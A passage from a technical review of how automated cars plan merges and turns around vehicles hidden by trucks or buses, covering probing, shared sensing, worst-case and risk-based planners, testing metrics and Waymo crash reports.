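| Several reactions, with probabilities that stay fixed | 56.25% | 15% | 9.1 s |

In one on-ramp scene, the approaching driver refused to yield. The full planner detected this and merged later, while two of the others predicted that he would yield and collided with his car. Two comparison planners merged slightly faster on average but had the highest collision rates.

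The samples are small. A merge rate of 37.5% is impossible with 20 runs, but all five rates fit 16 runs. With 16 runs, the full planner would have completed 12 merges and the next best 10, a difference that could easily be chance. The on-ramp result is stronger, although with no collisions in 20 runs, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 14%. Average speeds were between 1.5 and 3.6 metres per second, far below motorway ramp speeds, and nothing hid the other cars.

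### Other drivers as test subjects

A planner that probes is experimenting on other road users without their consent. A driver who brakes in response loses time, and the drivers behind may have to brake too. A gentle probe is fairer to the other driver and also more informative, because an aggressive one may force even unwilling drivers to brake. For example, if the ego vehicle moves halfway into the other driver's lane, 100% of drivers who are willing to yield and 90% of those who are unwilling might brake to avoid a crash. Braking would then raise the probability that the driver is willing from 50% to only 53%.

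Probing can disturb traffic less than driving passively. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) simulated an automated car making room for a human driver to change lanes where a lane was about to end. The car learned by probing how much space the driver wanted at 20 metres per second. Without this information, a passive car had to slow down more to open a wider gap, which disturbed the surrounding traffic more.

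People also test each other this way, as the merging drivers in Siebinga and colleagues' study did with their speed. But a planner can probe more often and more systematically than a person, so its designers need to decide how much it may impose on other drivers. Limiting the worst simulated outcomes helps prevent crashes, but the planner could still often make other drivers brake mildly. The cost function of Mustafa and colleagues includes collision risk but no penalty for making another driver brake. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's planner had such a penalty, which a probing planner could also use.

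The ego vehicle's position when it probes also matters. *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?* (2023) studied merging in congested traffic and found that drivers refused to give way significantly more often when the merging car was close to them than when it was close to the car in front. It recommends aiming for the middle or front of the gap. Probing a driver behind the trailer is useless until that driver can see the ego vehicle, so it makes sense for the ego vehicle to drop back on the ramp first.

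### Sharing what each vehicle sees

A car following the truck may have a clear view of the space behind the trailer. If it reports only the cars it detects, the ego vehicle cannot tell whether the rest of the lane is empty or out of that car's view. In *Share the Unseen*, by Nyberg and colleagues, vehicles and roadside sensors therefore report which areas they have seen to be free and when they measured them.

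Such a message is slightly out of date when it arrives. To allow for this, the tracker starts with everything the sender could not see, extends it to wherever a hidden road user could have driven since, and keeps only the places that its own record also marks as possibly occupied:

$$H_{\text{new}} = R(H_{\text{message}}, \Delta t) \cap H_{\text{own}}$$

Suppose a message shows that 60 metres of lane were free 0.4 seconds ago, and a hidden car could be travelling at up to 36 metres per second. The car could have driven up to 14.4 metres into this stretch from behind, so the tracker can still treat the other 45.6 metres as free if no car has changed lanes. After 1.7 seconds, a hidden car could be anywhere in the 60 metres.

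In the left-turn simulation described earlier, adding a roadside sensor did not help the planner without memory, because the passing vehicle hid the same part of a lane from that sensor. With both memory and radio, the ego vehicle kept its target speed throughout.

Nyberg and colleagues also tested the method with three real trucks on a test track. The ego vehicle, a truck with a semitrailer, needed part of the oncoming lane to turn right at a T-junction. A parked truck sent it messages ten times a second. When a moving construction truck hid part of the oncoming lane from both of them, the tracker correctly identified that part as still empty, even when several messages were lost. At the far end of the lane, where it had received no recent message, it allowed for the possibility that a vehicle had entered.

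The sender was parked in that test, but a moving car may misjudge its own heading, and an error of 1 degree misplaces a point 100 metres away by 1.7 metres, or half a lane. Nyberg and colleagues name this as a problem for future work. Neither test involved a merge.

At another test track, a roadside laser scanner let an automated car learn about vehicles and pedestrians before its own camera could see them. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), which describes the test, cautions that such results do not yet cover every step from an observation by a sensor outside the car to safety-certified control of the car.

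### Messages in ordinary language

In *UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, October 2025), simulated cars exchange short written messages. Each car broadcasts its position and direction of travel. The ego vehicle then selects the cars that are within 50 metres and heading towards where it plans to go. The selected cars send descriptions of the vehicles they detect, with a confidence level for each detection. A vision-language model, an AI model that handles images and text, uses these descriptions to choose an action such as "merge" or "no merge".

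In one example, a car on the motorway reported a vehicle that the merging car could not see. Across four scenes, the driving score, which combines progress, rule-keeping and comfort, was 80.3% with the full system and 48.9% without communication. It was 52.4% when every car sent everything and the ego vehicle did not combine the reports. These scores cover both merges and intersections, so they do not show how much the messages helped with merging alone. The selected messages took up 33 kilobytes, compared with 33,600 kilobytes when the cars also sent images.

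Several details would need to change for the ramp. A decision took about 1.5 seconds, in which a car moving at 25 metres per second travels about 37 metres. Under the model's instructions, a car more than 10 metres behind was far enough away to merge, a gap of 0.4 seconds at that speed. The system also ignores messages that do not make the model more confident in its plan. Taken literally, this rule could lead the system to discard a warning about a hidden car because the warning casts doubt on a plan to merge.

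### Missing, late and false messages

*UNCAP* leaves lost messages to future work, but *SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when written messages go wrong. The tests simulated 32 difficult scenes, each with four connected cars. The defence used language models to check each message for suspicious content and compare it with the receiver's own view, other cars' messages and earlier messages from the same sender.

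| Messages between the cars | Driving score | Vehicle collisions (lower is better) | Driving score with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 1.04 | |
| Correct and on time | 55.9% | 0.51 | |
| Some or all lost | 39.6% | 1.49 | Not reported |
| Late or repeated | 42.3% | 0.58 | 46.3% |
| False | 30.3% | 0.55 | 51.3% |
| False, with invented senders | 35.1% | 0.72 | 52.6% |

False messages lowered the driving score below that of cars that did not communicate, mainly because the cars completed less of their routes. Lost messages led to the most collisions, more than having no communication. A planner that relies on messages may therefore perform worse when they stop than one that never used them. In *Share the Unseen*, a lost message only leaves an area marked as possibly occupied.

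The defence recovered most of the loss caused by false messages, but one of its checks relies on comparing reports with what the ego vehicle can see. That check is weakest for the space behind the truck, which the vehicle cannot see and where it most needs the reports. *Share the Unseen* assumes that every report of free space is true, so a false report can remove a real car from its tracker, just as a perception error can.

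A planner that uses probabilities can allow for unreliable senders. Suppose there is an 18% chance of a car behind the truck, and another vehicle reports that the space is empty. The chance falls to 1.1% if senders miss 5% of the cars that are there, but only to 4.2% if they miss 20%. The planner should require stronger evidence to rely on a report of free space than on a warning, because a false report of free space can cause a crash, while a false warning usually causes a delay.

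### Roads with few transmitters

If four vehicles can see the gap and 5% of all vehicles can transmit, the chance that at least one of the four can report on it is about 19%. If 30% can transmit, the chance is 76%.

Sharing intentions requires more transmitters than sharing views, because only the car itself can transmit what it is about to do. *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023) simulated a highway merge in which one automated car could send its intention and four human-driven cars could not, so the merging car had to infer those four cars' intentions from their movements. But a report of free space also covers cars without a radio, so one well-placed sender is enough. The truck would be a good sender if it had rear-facing sensors.

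## Guarding against the worst hidden car

If the ego vehicle cannot find out what is behind the truck, its planner can still reject every plan that could lead to a crash with a hidden car. The planner computes the reachable sets of possible hidden cars under assumed limits on speed and acceleration, and accepts a plan only if the ego vehicle could still get to safety whichever of those cars is there.

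### A fallback at every step

An early method of this kind comes from Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*. Every tenth of a second, their planner joins a short piece of normal driving to an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a safe state. It then checks that

$$E(t) \cap R(t) = \varnothing \quad \text{for all } t \le t_s$$

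where $E(t)$ is the area the ego vehicle would occupy at time $t$, $R(t)$ is the area that any other road user could have reached by then, and $t_s$ is the time at which the ego vehicle reaches the safe state. If the check succeeds, the car drives the first piece and the planner repeats the process. If it fails, the planner tries slower versions. If they all fail, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre that passed the check one step earlier. A car that starts in a safe state therefore always has a checked way out.

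To compute $R(t)$ for hidden cars, the planner finds each point where its view of a relevant lane ends and places one virtual car there. This virtual car represents possible cars at every speed from zero to 110% of the speed limit and every heading within 22.5 degrees of the lane's direction. Each could accelerate at up to 10 metres per second squared in any direction, which could put it up to 5 metres from where it would have been at constant speed after one second, and up to 20 metres after two. The planner keeps only the part of this reachable area that a car following its lane could also reach.

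A gentle emergency manoeuvre needs more clear road than a hard one because it gives the hidden car more time to arrive. A car travelling at 9 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in 2.25 seconds. In that time, a hidden car travelling at 15.4 metres per second covers 35 metres. Braking half as hard doubles the stopping time, and the hidden car covers 69 metres.

Orzechowski and colleagues simulated a car joining a main road at a T-junction, where a container hid approaching traffic until the car was about 2 metres from the merge. When the planner ignored hidden cars, the car braked too late to avoid a collision if the other driver was speeding slightly and did not react. When the planner allowed for a possible hidden car, the car slowed down in time and stopped. If the road had been empty, it could have joined at about 2.4 metres per second.

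The simulated car also fell back on its emergency manoeuvre when no other car was around, because the planner did not slow down early enough to avoid needing it.

### The car that pulls out unseen

The guarantee depends on assuming limits on what hidden cars can do, such as a maximum speed. Without one, no car could ever join a main road from behind a building, because a fast enough car might always be coming. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, made this argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), sets out what drivers must do and what they may assume about each other. A car that follows the rules should never cause a crash, though it can still be hit.

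One rule defines the safe distance between a rear car at speed $v_r$ and a front car at speed $v_f$:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

In the worst case, the front car brakes at $b_f$, the hardest braking the rules allow. The rear car accelerates at $a$ during its response time $\rho$, then brakes at $b_r$, the least braking the rules require. If the calculated distance is negative, the safe distance is zero.

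This formula assumes that the rear driver can see the front car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that pulls out while a parked bus hides it. If the ego vehicle is driving steadily at 15 metres per second, responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the hidden car is travelling at 5 metres per second and could brake at 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is about 25 metres. If the car starts to pull out 40 metres ahead, the gap exceeds this distance. But the ego vehicle cannot respond until it sees the car, and the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. If the car comes into view after two seconds, only 20 metres are left.

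RSS therefore lets a driver assume that hidden cars move sideways only slowly. A car moving sideways at 0.3 metres per second would cover just 0.6 metres in those two seconds, too little to have entered the lane unseen, whereas at 1.5 metres per second it would cover 3 metres. Without a limit on the assumed sideways speed, the ego vehicle would have to slow down for every parked bus in case a car was already pulling out.

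The ego vehicle must follow the same rule and not pull out quickly from where others can't see it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the assumption to slowly moving obstructions, but it is hard to apply to the ramp. At 0.3 metres per second, crossing a 3.5-metre lane takes almost 12 seconds. A driver in the far lane who sees an empty space behind the truck has no reason to take that long, and the ego vehicle has only eight seconds before the ramp ends. The model allows different limits for different roads, but a limit high enough for ordinary motorway lane changes would rule out far fewer hidden cut-ins.

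### When a driver breaks the assumption

If a hidden driver moves over faster than the limit, the guarantee no longer holds. Once his car is visible, the ego vehicle must brake, and it must also swerve if that would avoid the crash without causing another. The cars may still collide, in which case the hidden driver would be responsible under RSS because he broke the rule about pulling out unseen.

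RSS sometimes leaves it unclear who is responsible for a crash. Suppose the ego vehicle is following a car that swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary one. At 30 metres per second, stopping takes 45 metres even with braking at 10 metres per second squared, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that motorway drivers often follow more closely than that. RSS therefore lets the ego vehicle assume that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front. If that driver isn't, the ego vehicle may hit the stationary car without breaking a rule, and the driver who broke one is not in the crash. The 2024 speed bounds for hidden motorway traffic avoid this assumption by using earlier sensor observations.

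Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if everyone follows the rules. On a road with human drivers, that condition will sometimes fail.

### Hoping for the best at a crest

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg and colleagues, July 2026) addresses the unnecessary emergency braking in the 2018 tests. Its planner looks for the plan that performs best in the expected case, in which visible cars keep their speed and no hidden car appears. But it considers only plans with a fallback that would avoid a collision in every allowed case. Unlike a contingency planner that weights its branches by probability, it gives the bad cases no weight when comparing these plans.

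The planner builds a tree of possible speeds over the next five seconds. At each of five levels, it tries 128 continuations of every plan it has kept, discards those that would hit a visible car or leave no safe fallback, and keeps the best-scoring plan in each of 32 speed bands. The fallback is to brake as hard as possible after a delay of one planning cycle, or 0.2 seconds. Because the planner checks for a fallback several seconds ahead, it can detect that its present speed will soon be too high.

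The test simulated a one-lane road over a crest, with no merging or steering. The sensors could see up to 50 metres at first, but only 15 metres near the top. Nyberg and colleagues ran each of three versions of the planner once with a clear road beyond the crest and once with a stationary car there.

| Planner | Clear road | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only visible cars | Stayed close to the target speed | Could not stop in time |
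| The same, with a safety filter that can override it | Braked hard anyway, then sped up until the filter intervened again | Stopped just in time |
| Checks for a fallback throughout the plan | Slowed down early, without emergency braking | Stopped in time |

The second and third versions were both safe in this test, so planning ahead improved the drive rather than the guarantee.

The limit on speed near the crest follows from the stopping distance. With 15 metres of sight, a 0.2-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car can stop for a stationary one only if

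$$0.2v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5} \le 15$$

which gives a speed of at most about 11.3 metres per second. The target speed was 15 metres per second, from which the car needs 25.5 metres to stop. A car that holds this speed until it is 25.5 metres from the crest therefore has to brake with full force. A car that is doing 14 metres per second 50 metres before the crest can brake at only 1 metre per second squared and be down to 11.3 by the time its view has shrunk to 15 metres.

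### A game against a hidden pursuer

A planner doesn't need to keep a whole manoeuvre clear of every place a hidden car could reach, because the ego vehicle can react once the car comes into view. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) models the problem as a game between the ego vehicle and a hidden driver who is trying to hit it.

The game has two stages. While the pursuer is hidden, the ego vehicle has to commit to a path, and the pursuer can choose the worst possible starting point and response. Once he is visible, the ego vehicle can respond to each of his moves. It can avoid a crash if and only if it has a path clear of other obstacles on which

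$$H(t) \cap D(t) = \varnothing \quad \text{at all times } t$$

where $H(t)$ is the set of states in which the pursuer could still be hidden. $D(t)$ is the danger zone, the set of states from which he could force a collision even after the ego vehicle has seen him.

Suppose the ego vehicle has moved into the oncoming lane to overtake a truck. It needs two seconds to drop back behind the truck or five to finish passing. If it is driving at 16 metres per second and an oncoming car at 20, the gap between them closes at 36 metres per second. A car that appears more than 72 metres away leaves time to drop back, so the danger zone extends 72 metres ahead. If the ego vehicle can see 100 metres ahead, it can safely start to overtake. A planner that required enough clear road for the full five-second pass before starting would need 180 metres. As the ego vehicle moves alongside the truck, dropping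 back takes longer and finishing the pass takes less time, so the planner has to recompute the danger zone at every step.

Zhang and Fisac tested a similar situation in a driving simulator, on a two-way highway with no central barrier. The ego vehicle started 10 metres behind a truck, both travelling at 12 metres per second. It dropped back for a better view, moved into the oncoming lane and sped up briefly. It then held its speed, so that it could still return behind the truck, until it could see that the lane ahead of the truck was free. In one run an oncoming car came into view but never entered the danger zone, so the ego vehicle finished overtaking. In another, the oncoming car appeared earlier and the ego vehicle went back behind the truck. A planner that avoided everywhere a hidden oncoming car could reach never pulled out.

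At a simulated T-junction where parked trucks hid some of the traffic, the stricter planner always stopped, while the game-based planner crossed without stopping when the other car was far enough away. The game-based planner also allowed a higher speed over a blind summit, which the ego vehicle approached at 30 metres per second.

These were single demonstrations. In the overtaking test, the danger came from oncoming traffic, which leaves the blind area quickly, unlike a car keeping pace with the truck. The planner also handles only one hidden car this way. For any others, it has to avoid the full reachable set, so a second possible car behind the truck could make it as cautious as the stricter planner.

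### Accepting a chosen amount of risk

Some planners keep the fallback but don't require it to cover every allowed case. In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) compute two paths that share a beginning. One makes progress and improves the view, and the other is the fallback. Each has its own speed limit, which falls as a risk score for the hidden area rises between two chosen thresholds.

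The risk score is based on the places that phantom vehicles could reach in four seconds at a constant speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. This assumption excludes hidden drivers who accelerate. The fallback's safety therefore depends on the assumed speeds and the chosen thresholds. Zheng and colleagues report safer and more efficient driving at blind intersections, in simulations and in physical experiments with a robot one-tenth the size of a car. They did not test a full-size car on a road.

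A controller published in October 2025 makes the choice of risk explicit. In Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, the designer sets a tolerance $\epsilon$, and the controller tries to keep the probability of staying safe, $\Psi$, at or above $1-\epsilon$. It estimates $\Psi$ in advance by simulating many approaches from each position $p$ and speed $v$. If $\Psi$ falls too low, the controller limits the acceleration $u$ so that

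$$\frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial v}u + \frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial p}v \ge -\eta\,\bigl(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ sets how quickly the car must return to the target. Suppose the target is 90%, the current estimate is 88% and $\eta$ is 0.2. The estimate must then rise by at least 0.4 percentage points per second. If getting closer lowers it by 2 points per second and each extra metre per second of speed lowers it by 3 points, the car must brake at 0.8 metres per second squared or more.

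The test simulated an intersection where pedestrians walked out from behind a parked truck. The table compares the controller with two more cautious methods. One braked briefly whenever it estimated a risk above zero, and the other used reachable sets to plan for the worst case. Each entry gives the share of 50 trials without a collision and the travel time.

| Start | Safety target | Controller with a risk tolerance | Braking at any risk | Worst-case planning |
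|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 m away, 2 m/s | 90% | 98%, 26.9 s | 100%, 55.5 s | 94%, 38.3 s |
| 120 m away, 6 m/s | 95% | 98%, 23.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 90%, 29.2 s |
| 60 m away, 2 m/s | 90% | 100%, 11.2 s | 98%, 22.6 s | 82%, 27.5 s |

The controller met its target each time and was the fastest of the three. The collisions in the last column are surprising, because a planner that prepares for the worst case should not hit anyone. Wang and colleagues explain that the planner's model of its own car's motion was not quite accurate. Its guarantee applied to a car that braked and accelerated slightly differently from the simulated one.

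The targets are far too low for real traffic. A 90% target allows a collision in one approach out of ten. Even if the tolerance were one in 10,000, a car that met ten such situations a day would crash about once every three years. Fifty trials are too few to confirm a rate anywhere near that low, since one collision in 50 is consistent with a true rate of about 9%. A much lower tolerance would also require far more simulated approaches to estimate $\Psi$, and a model that is accurate in rare cases.

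### The risk inside a guarantee

Setting the limits for a guarantee over all allowed cases means choosing how much risk to accept, just as setting a risk tolerance does. If one driver in 1,000 goes faster than the assumed maximum speed, the guarantee doesn't cover one hidden car in 1,000. Raising that maximum from 110% to 130% of the speed limit extends the guarantee to drivers between those speeds.

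The two approaches fail differently, as sets and samples do in tracking. A worst-case guarantee does not depend on the estimate of traffic density, but a probabilistic controller with a wrong estimate can accept a danger that the guarantee would have excluded. However, only the probabilistic controller can make some allowance for a driver whose behavior falls just outside the assumed limits.

Perception errors undermine both, but they are easier to overlook in a guarantee because the proof assumes that the sensor data are correct. Suppose the planner at the crest uses a sight distance of 17 metres when the true distance is 15. It then allows a speed of 12.1 metres per second instead of 11.3. If a stationary car is 15 metres away, the ego vehicle hits it at about 4.5 metres per second, even though the calculation was correct for 17 metres. Subtracting a 2-metre margin from the true 15 metres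 would lower the permitted speed to 10.4 metres per second, a small reduction for covering an error of that size.

A safety margin for hidden cars doesn't help if the detector misses a car in plain view. If the ego vehicle's path is blocked in one encounter out of 100 and the detector misses the obstacle one time in 1,000, the safety guarantee fails about once in 100,000 encounters. Theunisse evaluated set-based planners with uncertain perception, but Zhang and Fisac, Orzechowski and colleagues, and Nyberg and colleagues tested their planners with perfect perception.

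### Keeping a fallback through a lane change

After the ego vehicle changes lanes, braking is a less reliable fallback because of the car behind. The three planners have different criteria for a safe end to a fallback, and none requires enough room for a following car to stop in every case.

| Planner | Where a fallback may end | Cars behind the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Orzechowski and colleagues | Stopped in its own lane, or in a new lane with a safe time gap | Ignored in its own lane unless it cut in too closely |
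| Zhang and Fisac | Fully inside a lane in the right direction, stopped or at a safe distance from the car ahead | Not part of the condition |
| Nyberg and colleagues | Stopped | None, since all other traffic is assumed to be ahead |

A planner can reasonably ignore the cars behind the ego vehicle if it has been in its lane for some time, because their drivers are responsible for keeping their distance. If the ego vehicle has just entered the lane, the driver behind has had no chance to do so.

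Under RSS, a car joining a road whose traffic has priority must either be able to stop before entering it or be far enough ahead of the next car for that car to brake in time. With the braking and delay from the crest test, the ego vehicle needs 67.5 metres to stop from 25 metres per second, so it can still stop before the end of the 200-metre ramp only during the first 5.3 seconds. By then it must have confirmed that it will be far enough ahead of the next car.

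Suppose the ego vehicle and the car behind it are both travelling at 25 metres per second. The driver behind takes one second to respond, may accelerate at 1 metre per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 5. If the ego vehicle might brake at up to 8, the safe distance between them is 54 metres. Limiting the ego vehicle's braking to 5 reduces that distance by 23 metres, to 31, but adds the same 23 metres to the distance it needs to stop for anything ahead.

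Braking more gently therefore changes where in the gap the ego vehicle should be, but not the total gap it needs. Suppose the truck could also brake at 8 m/s², and the ego vehicle is 4.5 metres long with a delay of 0.2 seconds. The ego vehicle can enter 5 metres behind the trailer and 54 metres ahead of the next car if it brakes hard, or 28 metres behind the trailer and 31 metres ahead of the next car if it brakes more gently. Both need a gap of about 64 metres between the trailer and the next car.

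A hidden car makes the requirement much harder to meet. If the car could be travelling at 36 metres per second, the ego vehicle has to be 134 metres ahead of it, still allowing for the ego vehicle's own braking at up to 8 metres per second squared. If the tracker has ruled out hidden cars faster than 28 metres per second, the distance falls to 74 metres. The planner also has to confirm that the lane is empty over that whole distance. If part of it is out of view, a worst-case planner has to assume that a car is there and cannot guarantee that the merge is safe.

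While the ego vehicle is crossing the line, it may still be able to return to the ramp, much as the car in Zhang and Fisac's overtaking test can choose between dropping back and passing. A planner could therefore start moving the vehicle over before the whole lane is visible, provided that the vehicle could get back before any car that might appear reached it. This option lasts only while there is enough ramp left to return to and stop on.

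The safe distance also assumes that the driver behind responds as soon as the ego vehicle brakes. If the trailer has been blocking his view, he may not yet have noticed that a car has joined the lane. Each extra second before he responds adds at least 25 metres to the distance he needs.

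## Tests, crashes and recalls

Researchers check a planner's safety assumptions and its driver model in simulators, on recorded traffic and on real roads. Crash reports and recalls now add evidence from automated cars in everyday traffic.

### Simulated, recorded and real traffic

A simulator can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times, and the researchers always know where the hidden car is. But in many merging tests, including those of Kruse and colleagues, the simulated drivers follow the planner's own driver model, so the results can't show how often real drivers fit that model.

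Recorded traffic comes from real drivers, but the replayed cars can't react to the ego vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle merges 20 metres ahead of a recorded car that is travelling 3 metres per second faster. In the replay, the recorded car hits it 6.7 seconds later. A real driver could have avoided the collision by slowing at 0.23 metres per second squared, which takes little more than easing off the accelerator.

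How a recording was made also matters for testing occlusion. A drone films the cars on both sides of a truck, so researchers can hide one of them from the planner and then check the planner's estimate against the recording. A recording from a car's own sensors leaves out any car those sensors never detected.

Road tests involve real drivers and real blind areas, but dangerous encounters are rare. Suppose a hidden car cuts in dangerously in one merge out of 10,000. A test car that merges 50 times a day would meet one about every 200 days. If its planner failed to avoid a crash in one out of ten such encounters, the first crash would take about five and a half years on average. Researchers can stage the encounter on a test track, but then they decide what the hidden driver does.

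### Time to collision and hard braking

Because crashes are rare, many studies count milder events. One common measure is time to collision, the time until two cars would touch if both kept their present speeds:

$$T = \frac{d}{v_r - v_f}$$

Here $d$ is the gap, $v_r$ the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car. If the rear car is no faster, the time to collision is infinite, however small the gap. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls in 4 metres ahead of another car and both are travelling at 25 metres per second, so the time to collision is infinite. If the ego vehicle then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the driver behind brakes equally hard one second later, the cars collide about 1.2 seconds after the ego vehicle started braking.

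Situations with the same time to collision can require very different braking. A 3-metre gap closing at 1 metre per second and a 30-metre gap closing at 10 both give three seconds. The rear driver has to brake at 0.17 metres per second squared in the first case and at 1.7 in the second.

Averages can hide the worst runs. Jia and colleagues compared planners partly by the lowest time to collision in each scene, averaged over 100 scenes. If the lowest time is 8 seconds in each of nine runs and the tenth ends in a crash, the average is 7.2 seconds. Ten safe runs that each fall to 6 seconds would look worse. If a test calculates time to collision from the ego vehicle's own detections, a hidden car also has no effect on the result until it comes into view, when the time left may already be very short.

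The hard-braking rate is the number of times a car brakes harder than a chosen limit, divided by the number of runs, merges or kilometres. With the limit of 4 metres per second squared that Sunberg and Kochenderfer used, a planner would have a rate of zero if it made someone brake at 3.9 in every merge, or if it never detected the other car and hit it without braking.

Hard braking can also cause a crash. In a filing for a 2025 recall, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described a test vehicle that braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it in Las Vegas in April 2024. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. Four days later, another motorcyclist hit the back of a Zoox test vehicle in San Francisco. A test that counts only collisions in which the ego vehicle hits something ahead would miss rear-end crashes like these.

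### A search for the worst hidden car

Random tests rarely include the one hidden car that would cause a crash. In September 2026, Tan and colleagues published a method that searches for it. They randomly selected eight scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset that had a blind area relevant to the ego vehicle's plan. They did this before seeing any results and kept all eight.

The first stage works out what could be in the blind area. The program places possible vehicles along the hidden lanes and possible pedestrians at crosswalks, walkable areas and road edges. It gives each one several current speeds and several guesses about how it has been moving. Then it runs each guess backwards, frame by frame. For a vehicle on a straight road, one step back is

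$$v_{t-1} = v_t - a\,\Delta t, \qquad p_{t-1} = p_t - \tfrac{1}{2}(v_t + v_{t-1})\,\Delta t$$

where $v$ is speed, $p$ is position, $a$ is the guessed acceleration and $\Delta t$ is the time between frames. The program rejects a guess if the vehicle would have been in space that the sensors saw to be free, overlapped a visible road user, left the road or broken its physical limits. A possible position stays on the list as long as one guess survives.

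The dataset has ten frames a second. Suppose the guess is that a car drove into a stationary blind area at 15 metres per second and is now 5 metres inside. One frame ago it would have been 3.5 metres inside, still hidden, so a single frame of history can't rule out the guess. Five frames of history can, because four frames ago the car would have been a metre outside the blind area, in plain view.

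| Frames of history | Possible vehicles per scene | Possible pedestrians per scene | Fall in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,392 | 343 | |
| 5 | 3,155 | 311 | 7.19% |
| 10 | 2,993 | 289 | 12.13% |
| 20 | 2,777 | 268 | 18.45% |

Using 20 frames instead of 1 removed 18.12% of the possible vehicles and 21.67% of the possible pedestrians on average. Pedestrians are slower, so fewer of them could have come from far inside the blind area. Tan and colleagues describe these figures as averages of the eight scenes' percentages, but the figures match the percentage fall in the average counts, which gives more weight to scenes with many candidates.

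The total fell by between 4.57% and 35.44%, depending on the scene. It fell least where the same area stayed hidden throughout, as happens beside a truck that keeps pace with the ego vehicle. The table counts only positions, so the count doesn't change if the history rules out every fast car at a position but leaves a slow one possible. Knowing that no fast car could be there would greatly help a planner on a motorway.

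The second stage looks for the path that would do the most harm:

$$\min_{\tau_h}\ \max_{\tau_e}\ J(\tau_e, \tau_h)$$

Here $\tau_h$ is the hidden vehicle's path, $\tau_e$ is the ego vehicle's response and $J$ is a driving score. The score is 100 for the original plan and falls if the ego vehicle makes less progress, drives less smoothly or passes too close to the other vehicle. A collision scores minus infinity. The search proceeds in rounds:

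1. Starting from the positions and speeds that survived the first stage, the program generates paths that obey traffic rules and physical limits and collide with the ego vehicle's current plan.
2. For each path, it looks for the response with the highest score.
3. It picks the path that leaves the ego vehicle with the lowest such score.
4. It makes the response to that path the new plan and searches again, for as long as each round lowers the score.

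In six of the eight scenes, the program found a hidden vehicle that the ego vehicle would collide with if it kept to its original plan. The ego vehicle could avoid all six collisions by replanning, with final scores from 84.71 to 96.26 and an average of 91.24.

The first step alone would have classed six plans as dangerous. Allowing for a response is more informative, because most drivers' plans would also fail if the drivers never reacted. But the program picks each response already knowing the hidden vehicle's whole path, while a real planner learns of the vehicle only when it appears, so some collisions the test counts as avoidable may not be avoidable on the road. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and the paths cross 12 metres ahead when the other car comes into view. After a half-second delay, the ego vehicle would have to brake at 7.1 metres per second squared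 to stop in time. With two seconds' advance knowledge and no delay, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared would be enough.

### Why finding no collision proves nothing

A collision found by such a search shows that, under the stated rules of motion, a hidden vehicle could make the plan fail. Finding no collision is much weaker evidence that the plan is safe, because the program, like a planner's tree search, tries only some of the possible paths.

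Suppose one allowed path in 5,000 leads to a collision. If a search tries 3,000 paths at random, there is a 55% chance that it misses all the colliding paths. It would need to try about 15,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. Tan and colleagues aimed their search at collisions, so it should do better than random sampling, but there is no way to calculate how much better. They state that the results depend on the search budget and are not a formal guarantee.

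The search for responses is limited in the same way, so an escape might exist even if the search found none. The paths also don't cover drivers who break traffic rules.

### A bus, a delivery truck and an SUV

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars and to write the crash descriptions. Nyberg and colleagues cite three collisions from these records in which another vehicle blocked a Waymo robotaxi's view. They date the collisions October 2023, February 2024 and April 2024, but the first happened in September 2023 and the last in March 2024. For those two, they give the month in which Waymo filed the report.

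Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2023), from a website that republishes the filings, describes a crash in San Francisco. A Waymo car had stopped fully at a stop sign while a city bus crossed the intersection from the opposite direction. The Waymo car moved off while the bus was still passing. At the same time, a passenger car hidden by the bus entered from the crossing road, and the two cars collided in the middle of the intersection. The recorded speed was 13 km/h, and no injuries were reported. The description doesn't include whether the other driver also had a stop sign.

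The second crash, described in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), happened at a four-way stop in the same city. The Waymo car took its turn while an oncoming delivery truck was clearing the intersection. A cyclist behind the truck turned sharply left across the Waymo car's path. The car braked heavily from a recorded 18 km/h but still hit the cyclist, who reported minor injuries. According to the report, the cyclist had entered without stopping or yielding. *Driverless Waymo AV collides with bicyclist in SF accident* (Wessling, 2024) quotes a similar public statement, which also came from Waymo.

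The third took place in Phoenix. According to Platform Aeronaut's copy, a Waymo car was travelling in the right-hand lane at a recorded 40 km/h, and an SUV in the lane to its left had stopped behind queueing traffic. An oncoming driver turned left through the space in front of the SUV and crossed the Waymo car's path. A passenger in the other car reported a minor injury.

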